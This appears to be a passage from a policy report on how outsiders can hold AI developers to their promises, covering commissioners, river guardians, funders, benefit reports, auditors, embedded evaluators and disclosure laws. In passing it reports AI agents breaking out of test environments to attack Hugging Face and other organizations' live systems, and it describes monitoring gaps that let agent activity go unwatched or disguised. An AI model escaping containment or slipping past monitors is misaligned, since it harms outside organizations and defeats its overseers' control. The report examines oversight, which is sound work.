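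Commissioners used the review power twice in the Act's first decade, according to *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a report by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, carried out both reviews. She told the committee that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to make a body act, but that reviews are expensive and commissioners rely on ministers to pay for them.

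Howe's best-known intervention was as a witness in 2017 at the public inquiry into the M4 relief road, a 23-kilometer motorway that the Welsh government wanted to build across the wetlands south of Newport. In her *Summary Proof of Evidence* (Howe, 2017), she told the inquiry that the road was not in the best interests of future generations and that there were better ways to spend £1 billion. The government, which had appointed her, called her suggestions "wholly unwarranted" (Clark, 2018, *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism*). After 83 days of hearings, the inspector recommended building the road.

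Mark Drakeford, who had since become First Minister, refused in June 2019. He gave two reasons in *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor around Newport* (Drakeford, 2019) and wrote that either was enough. The cabinet had decided the government could not afford the road, and he gave the damage to wildlife and a historic landscape more weight than the inspector had. He dealt with the 2015 Act in one short paragraph, concluding only that a refusal would not breach it.

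The letter is weak evidence for the claim, often made by supporters, that the decision is the Act's greatest success. Howe may have influenced Drakeford's view of the environmental damage, but the cost would have stopped the road anyway. Clark (2019) reports in *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act* that within weeks of the decision she was arranging a meeting with his government about their "fundamental differences" over what the Act requires. The case is better evidence of her independence, since she publicly opposed a project that the ministers who appointed and funded her wanted to build.

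Members of the public have had less success in court. When Neath Port Talbot council decided to close a secondary school, campaigners argued that it had breached the Act. The council replied that the Act's duties were general and gave no individual a right to sue, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Court refuses permission for challenge to decision by Welsh council*. Mrs Justice Lambert agreed and refused to let the case go to a full hearing. She called the duty "deliberately vague, general and aspirational" and said it applied to a class of people rather than to individuals, according to BBC News' *Law to protect future generations in Wales 'useless'*. She also thought the closure was consistent with the council's published objectives, so the campaigners would probably have lost anyway.

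Opponents of a new cancer center tried a similar argument in *Lewis v Welsh Ministers* (2022), claiming that ministers had put short-term need first. According to the Caerphilly Observer, the current commissioner, Derek Walker, has written that no attempt to use the Act in this kind of case has received the court's permission to proceed.

Some of the Act's other duties may be easier to enforce. Caer Smyth, a law lecturer at Cardiff University, told the Senedd committee that a court could probably review whether a public body had taken account of the long term at all, but could not review whether the body had given it enough weight. Directors of a public benefit corporation have similar freedom when they balance its mission against profit.

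The committee recommended letting the commissioner bring legal challenges, and having the Senedd rather than ministers appoint the commissioner and fund the office. Accounting rules currently prevent the commissioner from saving money for a future review. The previous government opposed stronger enforcement, and its minister called the lack of enforceable rights an "intentional policy choice". Some public bodies worried that they would be less open with a commissioner who might sue them.

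That worry has some basis, because advice does get results. All 13 of Wales's public services boards, which bring together councils, health boards and others, are now working on climate risk assessments. Only half were doing so before Walker's 2025 report, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026). But doing a climate assessment is a much smaller sacrifice for a board than giving up a motorway.

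### The guardians of the Whanganui River

The Māori tribes, or iwi, of New Zealand's Whanganui River campaigned for their rights over it for more than a century. In the settlement that followed, the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* made the river a legal person, as a company is. It can own property, sign contracts and go to court, and it now owns the parts of its bed that used to belong to the state.

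A river cannot act for itself, so the Act created an office called Te Pou Tupua, which two people hold jointly. The iwi (tribes) with interests in the river nominate one, and the government nominates the other. They must act in the river's interests and find ways to report to the iwi and the subtribes (hapū). The river's guardians can act for an existing legal person that owns the damaged riverbed, whereas a patient or a future citizen has no injury to complain of until the harm happens.

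Officials who make certain decisions affecting the river must "recognise and provide for" its legal status and its values, and explain in writing how they did so. They keep their discretion. The Act does not affect existing private property or water rights. A power company diverts part of the river's headwaters to generate electricity, under permits that run until 2039, and the guardians cannot simply cancel them.

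The first two guardians, Dame Tariana Turia and Turama Hawira, took office in 2017. Gerrard Albert, a Whanganui iwi leader, described their role as "active rather than symbolic", according to Scoop's *Historic Inauguration Ceremony Welcomes Te Pou Tupua* (2017). Their first tests were modest ones, the removal of power lines that crossed the river and a change to the permit for a cycle bridge, as the Whanganui Chronicle reported. Much of their work since has been talking to the people who manage the river and its catchment. For example, Te Pou Tupua was among the opening speakers at a 2024 workshop on keeping soil out of the water, according to EOS Ecology's *Awhipapa* (2025). The guardians are not publicly known to have sued anyone.

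A dispute over bottled water showed how the river's status can help other people. In 2018 a company applied to pump and sell groundwater in Whanganui, and 33 of the 37 public submissions opposed the plan. Officials found that pumping would have no direct physical effect on the river, according to RNZ's *Whanganui iwi leader slams plan to bottle and sell bore water*, and the company got its permit. A hapū then appealed to the Environment Court, arguing partly that the plan was inconsistent with the river's values in the 2017 Act, according to the Whanganui Chronicle. The Act gave the hapū a legal argument, but its members had to bring the case themselves.

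### Funders who bargain for patients

Charities that pay for new medicines can ask for more than a commissioner, because the company wants their money. The Gates Foundation requires companies and universities that accept its grants to make the resulting products available at an affordable price to the people in developing countries who need them most. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which governments and foundations set up in 2017 to pay for vaccine research, attaches similar conditions to its funding. Patients don't sign these contracts, but the funder can enforce them in its own name.

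Both funders have planned for companies that break their promises. CEPI's contracts often include a step-in right, which lets it bring in another manufacturer if the first one can't or won't supply the vaccine on the agreed terms. When the Gates Foundation buys shares in a company, it can usually withdraw its investment if the company abandons its charitable commitments. For example, if the foundation paid $50 million for shares that are now worth $20 million, and the contract lets it sell them back at whichever price is higher, the company would have to pay $50 million, probably at a bad time.

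The Covid pandemic tested CEPI's conditions. In January 2020, CEPI paid Moderna about $1 million to make the first batch of its vaccine for human trials, and Moderna accepted CEPI's principles on fair access. Moderna then sold most of its early supply to rich countries. It did not agree to supply Covax, the international program for poorer countries, until May 2021. That October, The New York Times reported that about one million Moderna doses had reached low-income countries, compared with more than eight million of Pfizer's. CEPI is not publicly known to have intervened. By the time Moderna had plenty of doses to spare, demand had fallen and Covax turned many of them down.

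CEPI had little leverage over Moderna. The US government committed about $2.5 billion to the same vaccine, roughly 2,500 times as much as CEPI, and wanted doses for Americans. Handing production to a new manufacturer would also have been hard, because that manufacturer would have needed Moderna's know-how as well as permission.

A funder can get better terms when the company is small. When Elon Musk was a major donor to OpenAI, he might have obtained a written agreement giving an independent body the right to enforce its promise of openness. Now that OpenAI gets its money from investors, very few foundations could offer enough money to demand anything similar.

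### The commission that advised OpenAI's nonprofit

In April 2025, while OpenAI was negotiating its restructuring with the attorneys general, it appointed a commission to advise on its philanthropy. The advisers were the labor leader Dolores Huerta, the former media executive Monica Lozano, the health foundation president Robert Ross and the political adviser Jack Oliver, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to fix its image problem*. Daniel Zingale, a former California official, coordinated their work. The commission had 90 days to produce a preliminary report, and OpenAI told it to focus on California.

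The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025) heard from more than 500 people and 100 organizations. It said the organizations represented over seven million Americans, which is fewer than one in a thousand people worldwide. It also acknowledged that some communities were skeptical of the process because they had seen too much consultation that changed nothing.

Its ten recommendations went well beyond philanthropy. They included a binding charter of values, a board loyal first to the mission, guaranteed money from the business and continued supervision by the attorneys general. They also called for a fast emergency fund for community groups, a formal system for showing how public comments had changed decisions, and an independently written report card, a year later, on how OpenAI and its competitors were keeping their promises.

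OpenAI acted fastest on funding. The day after the report came out, its *A $50 million fund to build with communities* announced an initial $50 million fund for nonprofits and community organizations. According to Newsday, that was more than twice the $23 million in assets OpenAI's nonprofit had reported for 2023. The nonprofit's grants that December came from this fund.

The commission's influence on governance is harder to judge. The restructuring agreements kept the attorneys general involved and required an annual public report, but the two states negotiated those terms themselves. OpenAI has not publicly adopted the binding charter or given community groups a formal part in its decisions. Critics produced the closest things to the report card, including Not For Private Gain's review of the restructuring agreements. The commission had no power to require any of this, and its members had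 no continuing role in which to raise objections.

### Who could speak for humanity

| Representative | Who chooses | Access to documents | Can it block a decision? | Can it sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh commissioner | Welsh ministers | Yes, during a review | No | No special right |
| Te Pou Tupua | Iwi and the government together | No general right | Only as owner of parts of the riverbed | Yes, in the river's name |
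| CEPI | Its own board | Whatever the contract allows | It can stop paying | Yes, under its contracts |
| OpenAI Nonprofit Commission | OpenAI | Whatever OpenAI offered | No | No |

A representative for humanity would need something like CEPI's right to sue, the Welsh commissioner's access to documents, and more independence than the OpenAI commission had. An AI developer could grant the right to sue and access to documents by contract, as the Plant Treaty does by naming FAO as a beneficiary that can enforce its terms. Deciding who should choose the representative is harder. Attorneys general answer to the voters of one state. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors and have the job of serving a purpose, so nobody outside the trust can replace them for misjudging what people want.

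The United Nations could appoint a representative, which would give nearly every country a say. But its members include governments that want AI for surveillance or war, and they could take years to agree on a name, given how slowly the seabed negotiations have gone.

Random selection would be harder for a company or a government to manipulate. A hundred people chosen at random from the whole world would include about 17 Indians, 17 Chinese and four Americans. In Ireland, a randomly chosen assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the country's abortion ban, and voters then approved a change in 2018. A global assembly of about 100 people met online before the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow, but no government had to respond to it. Ordinary people would struggle to assess a model's safety tests, and whoever briefed them would have a lot of influence. They would probably do better at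 choosing a professional representative, and at dismissing one who had become too friendly with the company.

That kind of friendliness is a danger. CEPI needs vaccine makers to work with it, and in 2018 it replaced its detailed access policy with a shorter, vaguer one after companies complained. The charity Médecins Sans Frontières objected, but it had no vote. A representative with too much power can also lose the job. Israel's commissioner for future generations could delay legislation, and the post lasted for a single term.

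Howe's opposition to the M4 relief road suggests that capture is not inevitable, even when the same ministers control the appointment and the budget. Still, funding the office in advance would help more than relying on each representative to be as independent as Howe. If a developer put $50 million into a separate trust that earned 4% a year, the representative would have $2 million a year for staff and lawyers, and the developer could not cut off the money after an unwelcome report.

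Critics also say that such a person would represent nobody. No one can ask people born in 2100 what they want, and people alive now disagree about how fast AI should develop. The Whanganui guardians have a good answer to this objection because communities with a long connection to the river help choose them and hear from them, but humanity has no equivalent communities.

The objection is weaker when the promise is precise. FAO doesn't need to ask farmers for their views to check whether a seed company has paid its percentage. Similarly, a representative could check whether a developer had run its promised safety tests without claiming to know what eight billion people think. But if she had to decide whether OpenAI "benefits all of humanity", she would mostly be giving her own opinion, and the directors could fairly ask why it should count for more than theirs.

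## Reports, audits and outside inspectors

A representative of the public can object only to what she knows about, and most of what outsiders know about an AI developer comes from the developer. People use the word "accountability" for several ways of learning more, and some are much better than others. For example, a restaurant that promises a clean kitchen could print its cleaning record on the menu, or pay an accountant to compare the menu with the cleaners' time sheets, or a health inspector could arrive unannounced and open the fridge. If the kitchen had rats, the cleaning record and the accountant's report could still look good, but the restaurant would fail the inspection.

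American benefit companies mostly report on themselves, while France requires similar companies to hire an auditor. In November 2026, OpenAI went further and agreed to let four outside organizations work inside the company.

### Reports that few companies wrote

Every two years, a Delaware public benefit corporation must send its stockholders a statement giving the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts under those standards, and its own assessment of how well the company did. The board picks both the objectives and the standards, and nobody outside the company has to check the statement. For example, a literacy company might aim to teach 500 adults a year to read, adopt a standard reading test, and report that 430 passed. Two years later, the board could switch to counting "adults reached by our program" and report 2,000.

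States that follow the model benefit corporation law generally require a company to report every year, publish the report on its website, and assess itself against a standard written by an independent organization. The model law does not require an audit.

*An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), by J. Haskell Murray, a law professor at Belmont University, found that fewer than one in ten early benefit corporations had complied with the reporting rule. Maxime Verheyden also found low compliance in 2018. Many of these companies were tiny, and their owners may not have known about the rule. Those who did had little to fear, because the model law sets no fine and allows only shareholders and a few others to complain.

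Minnesota has a tougher rule. A public benefit corporation that fails to file its annual report loses its status. This is easy to enforce because an official only has to check a date, but it also lets a company that no longer wants the status drop it by not filing.

### Anthropic's account of itself

Anthropic has done much more than Delaware law requires. It made its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) public and plans to publish one every year. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei promises "concrete proof of our progress" and writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take that progress on faith. The report divides the company's mission into five "pillars", each describing a world Anthropic would like to see, and ends with commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

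The first pillar is "The technical problems of AI safety are solved". The web page for Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* defines this as a world in which developers can build and release powerful AI without "severe, irreversible harms". A catastrophe would prove that the problems aren't solved, but they could remain unsolved through ten years without one. Smaller accidents are hard to classify. During cybersecurity tests, models that Anthropic meant to keep isolated broke into the live systems of three organizations because the test machines had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic could reasonably call that harm neither severe nor irreversible, but its one-sentence definition doesn't settle whether that is correct.

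An outsider can more easily test a narrower claim, such as "our monitors cover everything our AI agents do inside the company". In March 2026 a researcher from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring system. The researcher found a bug that left agents unwatched if other agents had started them. It was also fairly simple to change a setting so that an agent's activity no longer appeared to come from Anthropic's coding tool. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes these weaknesses as previously unknown, so even an honest report by Anthropic could not have mentioned them.

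The fifth pillar is "AI's benefits are shared by everyone", and several stories in the foreword relate to it. In Burkina Faso, a team working with the International Rescue Committee used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to turn clinic registers into dashboards. According to the dashboards, health workers attended only 1,762 births, although over 6,000 women had visited for prenatal care. The World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, which used to take up to a day.

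The Rescue Committee or WHO could contradict these figures if they were wrong. But checking the stories would neither prove nor disprove the pillar, because a handful of good projects provides very little evidence of how the benefits of AI are spread. Anthropic also asked 81,000 people in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, but all of them were already Claude users. A better test would be the share of Claude's use that comes from the poorest half of the world's countries, measured the same way every year. If that share fell from 10% to 7%, anyone could see that the company was moving away from its goal.

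A company sometimes has a good reason to withhold the evidence for a claim. According to the foreword, cyberdefenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. An outsider would need the list of flaws to verify that, but publishing it before everybody had fixed them would help attackers. An auditor could check the claim in confidence.

Daniela Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic directly controls only some of the outcomes it hopes for. That is fair, but it means a pillar can fail without anyone at the company breaking a promise.

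### OpenAI's first mission report

OpenAI Group's first annual report on its mission was due around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring. OpenAI had not published it when Not For Private Gain reviewed the restructuring agreements in September, and it is unclear whether the company has done so since. The company committed to demonstrating progress toward the mission, which leaves it a lot of discretion.

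The campaigners proposed eight topics, several of which would produce statements that could be checked and found false. They want OpenAI to give specific numbers for the money and staff that support the Safety and Security Committee, name the directors it counts as independent, and state the standard it uses to decide. They also ask whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon and whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers.

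If OpenAI reported that four full-time employees support the committee, the attorneys general could ask to meet them, and readers could compare the number with the following year's. No one could disprove a statement that the committee "receives robust support".

OpenAI Group must also give its stockholders the statement that Delaware law ordinarily requires, by about October 2027. It must include objectives, standards and facts, so it may be more informative than the public report. Microsoft will receive it as a stockholder, but the public has no right to a copy.

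### France's mission-led companies

A French law of 2019 lets a company call itself a *société à mission*, or mission-led company, if it accepts outside checks on its mission. The company must write a purpose and a set of social and environmental goals into its articles, the French equivalent of a certificate of incorporation. It must also set up a mission committee, separate from the board and with at least one employee on it, that can demand any document it needs and reports to the shareholders every year. A company with fewer than 50 employees can appoint one person instead of a committee.

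An independent verifier approved by the national accreditation body then checks whether the company is meeting its goals. It does this at least every two years for larger companies, and the company must publish the verifier's opinion on its website. The verifier may find that the company met its goals, that it missed them, or that there isn't enough evidence to tell.

The food group Danone was the first listed company to adopt the mission-led form. In June 2020 more than 99% of shareholders' votes approved the change, which added four goals to its articles of association, including better health through food. Within nine months, the board dismissed Emmanuel Faber, the chair and chief executive who had championed the idea, after investment funds unhappy with the share price pushed for his removal. The mission committee had no say in this. Danone remained a mission-led company, and its verifier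 kept checking the goals in the articles, which don't cover who runs the business.

More than 1,000 companies had taken the status by the end of 2022. Most were small, but they include La Poste, the post office. The verifiers' published opinions have been mostly favorable, perhaps because companies take their goals seriously or because they choose goals they would have met anyway. Verifiers usually check a company against numerical targets that it has derived from its articles. At a large company, changing the articles generally takes a two-thirds vote of the shareholders, but management can change the targets much more easily.

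If the verifier concludes that a company has missed its goals, a public prosecutor or "any interested person" can ask a court to make it stop using the label. This gives far more people a right to complain than Delaware does, and a consumer group might well qualify. The sanction is mild. The court can't use this procedure to make the company pay damages or pursue its goals, and apparently no court has yet taken the label away. Losing it would hurt a yogurt brand that advertises its values, but would probably do little to a company whose customers are paying for the best available model.

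### Auditors and the people who hire them

Illinois's SB 315 (2026) requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the rules on these frameworks, as Charnock and colleagues note. Developers choose their own auditors, as French companies do.

The Indian state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan sent independent teams to take their own readings. The auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but the independent teams found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that somebody had made them up.

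For about half of 473 factories, the researchers then assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, and rechecked some of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

Most AI evaluators care a great deal about the risks they study, so there's no reason to assume they invent results as some of Gujarat's auditors apparently did. But a developer can choose among only a few qualified groups, and each has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Rechecking their work is also much harder than measuring a chimney's emissions again, because a second team can't easily repeat an examination of a confidential model that the developer has since replaced.

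### Four evaluators inside OpenAI

Until 2026, most outside evaluators tested a nearly finished model over the internet, shortly before its release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. Such tests would not have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was running its own internal tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) makes the same argument and concludes that outside evaluators need the same access as employees.

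By then the heads of both leading American developers had promised something close to it. Dario Amodei said Anthropic would give an outside team desks, company laptops and "ongoing access". Sam Altman then pledged "employee-like access" at OpenAI on 12 September. Ten days later, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for assessors to work to, including time for the company to fix problems before the assessors publish them.

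The four agreements that OpenAI announced in November cover different subjects.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training records and monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, so that OpenAI can find and fix faults | Researchers who study models' internal workings, using Goodfire's own software |
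| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run based on trial and reward | Samples of the model at various stages, with test and monitoring records from the run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected tests |

Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped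 rules of access". Seven weeks earlier, Apollo had argued for more access.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that OpenAI presented the program as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge. He praises OpenAI's choice of partners and thinks the program may well satisfy the accord, but he reads the omission as a retreat from Altman's stronger promise.

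The limits on conversation may matter most. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, but OpenAI would know whom it had asked for. An engineer with bad news therefore couldn't discuss it with Apollo without OpenAI knowing, and dismissed researchers say that staff there are already afraid to speak openly. A frank conversation might have helped in May, when one team noticed the agents' messages but did not understand what they meant.

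### Money, scope and publication

Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI provides the computing power, equipment and workspace. The computing power is a valuable contribution. When METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they spent roughly $400,000 on AI tools to go through about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. Few nonprofits could pay for that regularly. Even without a fee, Transluce isn't fully independent of OpenAI, because it hopes to return in early 2027 for a broader assessment and needs OpenAI's agreement.

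Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favor, but OpenAI might still want to buy it, which makes it an unusual choice of inspector. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the work looks much like a contractor's.

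OpenAI's protocol has rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. OpenAI also reviews and approves each member of Transluce's team, and can reject someone over a conflict of interest. This is a reasonable way to keep out people close to a competitor, but the public has more reason to worry about evaluators who are too close to OpenAI, and OpenAI is badly placed to screen for that.

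An honest inspector can still fail if the inspection's scope is too limited, as the case of the hospital monitor in Asheville showed. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. METR sets its own priorities, but only within a training run that it and OpenAI have agreed on. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer that controls the timing of assessments may invite evaluators in when it expects good results. They want continuous assessments where possible. They also discuss surprise visits, which are normal in nuclear safeguards and restaurant hygiene but would be expensive if a developer had to interrupt a large training run.

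To protect itself, Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A developer that refuses an important request will at least have to explain why.

The evaluators can't publish everything they learn. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Internal models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, so Transluce could discover a similar danger in December and be unable to tell the public.

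Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in October. If OpenAI won't confirm this and the logs are outside Apollo's scope, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined, and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can't demand that Apollo remove a finding just because it is unfavorable.

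METR has already worked under a similar rule in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That is a plausible reason, and METR was free to state its overall conclusions about risk and to disclose which findings depended on the missing material. Readers still have to trust METR on a lot, but that is better than having to trust Anthropic, provided METR does not depend on the company's goodwill.

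If Transluce and OpenAI disagree, the dispute goes to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also go to the committee directly, and the committee will receive its findings without redactions. This direct access may be the most valuable part of the arrangement, because the committee's part-time members will now hear about the company's safety tests from somebody who doesn't work there. Charnock and colleagues would also send serious unresolved concerns to a government body, a step that Transluce's published terms don't include.

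Transluce does not say whether OpenAI could end the six-week pilot early. OpenAI hardly needs that right, because the pilot ends in January and the company can decline to arrange another visit. American meat companies, by contrast, can't legally slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present, so a company that sent the inspector home would have to stop work. An AI developer would be in the same position if it had to pause its training runs whenever the outside assessors left.

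## Legal liability for published promises

No law requires OpenAI to keep its outside assessors, but if it stopped using them and continued to advertise that it did, it could be breaking the law against deceptive business practices. That law makes a company answerable for what it tells the public, even if it made no such commitment in a contract or its certificate of incorporation. More specific statements are easier to enforce.

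### How a web page becomes a legal claim

The federal ban on deceptive business practices covers statements likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that would affect the customer's decision. The states have similar laws. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practices, and the attorney general can enforce it without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone or that any particular customer lost money.

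False advertising law can apply to statements that look nothing like advertisements. In the 1990s, Nike answered critics of its Asian suppliers with press releases and letters defending conditions in the factories. Marc Kasky, an activist, sued under California's Unfair Competition Law. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate, but the state's supreme court held in 2002 that the law on false advertising could apply. Nike settled the following year for $1.5 million, which went to a group that monitors factories. Kasky claimed no injury of his own, but California then let anyone sue on behalf of the public. Voters changed that in 2004, and a private plaintiff must now have lost money or property.

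Investors can bring a separate claim under securities law if they show that a company knowingly or recklessly misled them about something important and that they lost money as a result. Suppose Anthropic told stockholders that it tested whether each model could help with biological weapons, and its share price then fell 10% from the first day's close of $97 on news that it had skipped a test. Someone who had bought 100 shares at that close would lose $970, and thousands of investors could sue together. Buyers who can trace their shares to the offering have an easier case if the false statement was in the prospectus, because the company is liable for important false statements there even if they were honest mistakes. All of the money would go to investors, so a person harmed by the untested model would need some other claim.

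Both kinds of law punish misleading statements, so a company can usually avoid liability by announcing that its policy has changed. To prove that a broken promise was deceptive, the plaintiff has to show that the company never meant to keep it, or that the promise misdescribed what the company was already doing.

### Puffery

Courts call a claim "puffery" when it is so vague or boastful that no reasonable person would rely on it, such as "the best coffee in the world." A judge has no way to find that claim false, and a customer who sued after taking it literally would be unlikely to win.

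The same reasoning protects corporate ethics statements. Mark Hurd, the chief executive of Hewlett-Packard, resigned in 2010 after an investigation found that he had broken the company's code of conduct, which he had publicly championed. The share price fell and stockholders sued. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against them, because a code of conduct is "inherently aspirational" and does not imply that everyone always follows it. The court also worried that ruling otherwise would turn every breach of an ethics code into securities fraud.

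The protection for puffery has limits, as the case against the software company SolarWinds shows. After Russian hackers hid malicious code in one of its products, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, sued the company in 2023 for misleading investors about its security. In July 2024 a New York judge dismissed the claims about press releases, blog posts and podcasts because he considered the statements in them puffery. But he let the SEC pursue a fraud claim over a page on the company's website that described specific practices, such as strong passwords and limits on who could reach sensitive systems. According to the SEC, the company's own staff knew these descriptions were wrong. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so the claim never went to trial.

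"Benefit humanity" is like Hewlett-Packard's code because it describes a hope about the distant future that nobody could prove false today. "We will test before release" is much closer to the SolarWinds page, since records would show whether anyone ran the tests. But a company could run one weak test, or use a model internally for months without "releasing" it. "We run these five tests, and publish the results, before any customer or employee uses a model" would leave less room for argument.

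Companies' lawyers know that a developer runs almost no legal risk by publishing only its mission, but that publishing a testing schedule as well gives plaintiffs a specific promise to sue over. On its own, the law on misleading statements therefore encourages developers to make vague promises.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included having insiders and outsiders test their models before release, protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and publishing what their models could and couldn't do. Nine more companies signed up over the following year. Nobody was assigned to monitor the commitments, and there was no penalty for breaking them. The Federal Trade Commission could in principle have treated a broken commitment as a deceptive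 statement, but no such case is publicly known.

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani checked in 2025 whether the companies had kept their commitments. They divided the commitments into specific criteria and gave a company credit for each criterion they found public evidence it had met. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Scores were lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

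The study measures disclosure more than conduct. A company that guards its weights carefully but doesn't disclose how would score zero, and companies have some reason to keep security measures private. Some of the companies, such as the data supplier Scale AI, also did not mainly build large models. High scores need the same caution, since less than a year after OpenAI came first, its agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

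Still, outsiders could do this study only because the commitments were fairly specific. They could not have given the sixteen companies percentage scores for benefiting humanity.

### Laws that hold a developer to its own framework

California does more than punish misleading statements. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does about the risk. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue is above $500 million and it has trained a model with a very large amount of computing power.

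Requiring a company to "comply with" its framework removes most of the difficulties that plaintiffs face elsewhere. The attorney general has to show only that the company did not do what it had written, not that anyone read the framework, relied on it or lost money. According to the law firm Steptoe, he can seek up to $1 million per violation, and whistleblowers inside a company can sue over retaliation.

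Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. A California Legislature analysis lists the changes, including cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million and removing contractors from the whistleblower protections. Legislators also exempted false statements made in good faith, if they were reasonable in the circumstances. Developers send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of models used only internally, and the public doesn't see them.

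A maximum fine of $1 million is not much of a deterrent. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face attack adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On a training run that cost $1 billion, that would be $200 million, or 200 times the maximum fine. Companies probably worry more about the publicity and legal discovery that come with a lawsuit.

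The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, requires safeguards against a misbehaving model once the model's cyber capabilities reach "High", at least for large-scale internal use. But the framework describes the risk as involving a model that can also work on its own for long periods, so a reader could take that ability as a further condition. OpenAI said that the Midas Project had misread the framework, and also that the wording was "ambiguous". California is not publicly known to have acted on the complaint. If a company can defend itself by pointing out that its rules are unclear, it has little reason to make them clearer.

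New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows California's model and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Companies must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has added a requirement for a yearly outside audit. The EU's AI Act has the largest penalties of these laws. Companies can meet its duties for the most capable models by following a code of practice, which also calls for a safety framework. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to fine these companies in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

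These laws passed partly because they require what the big developers were already doing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the more demanding state bills had failed while those mirroring industry practice became law. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law. Under that law, the company would still choose most of the rules it had to obey.

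### OpenAI's two frameworks

A developer that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to promise less in it. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as the document that applies under SB 53 and the EU code. Its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which differs in several important ways, stayed in force as company policy.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
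|---|---|---|
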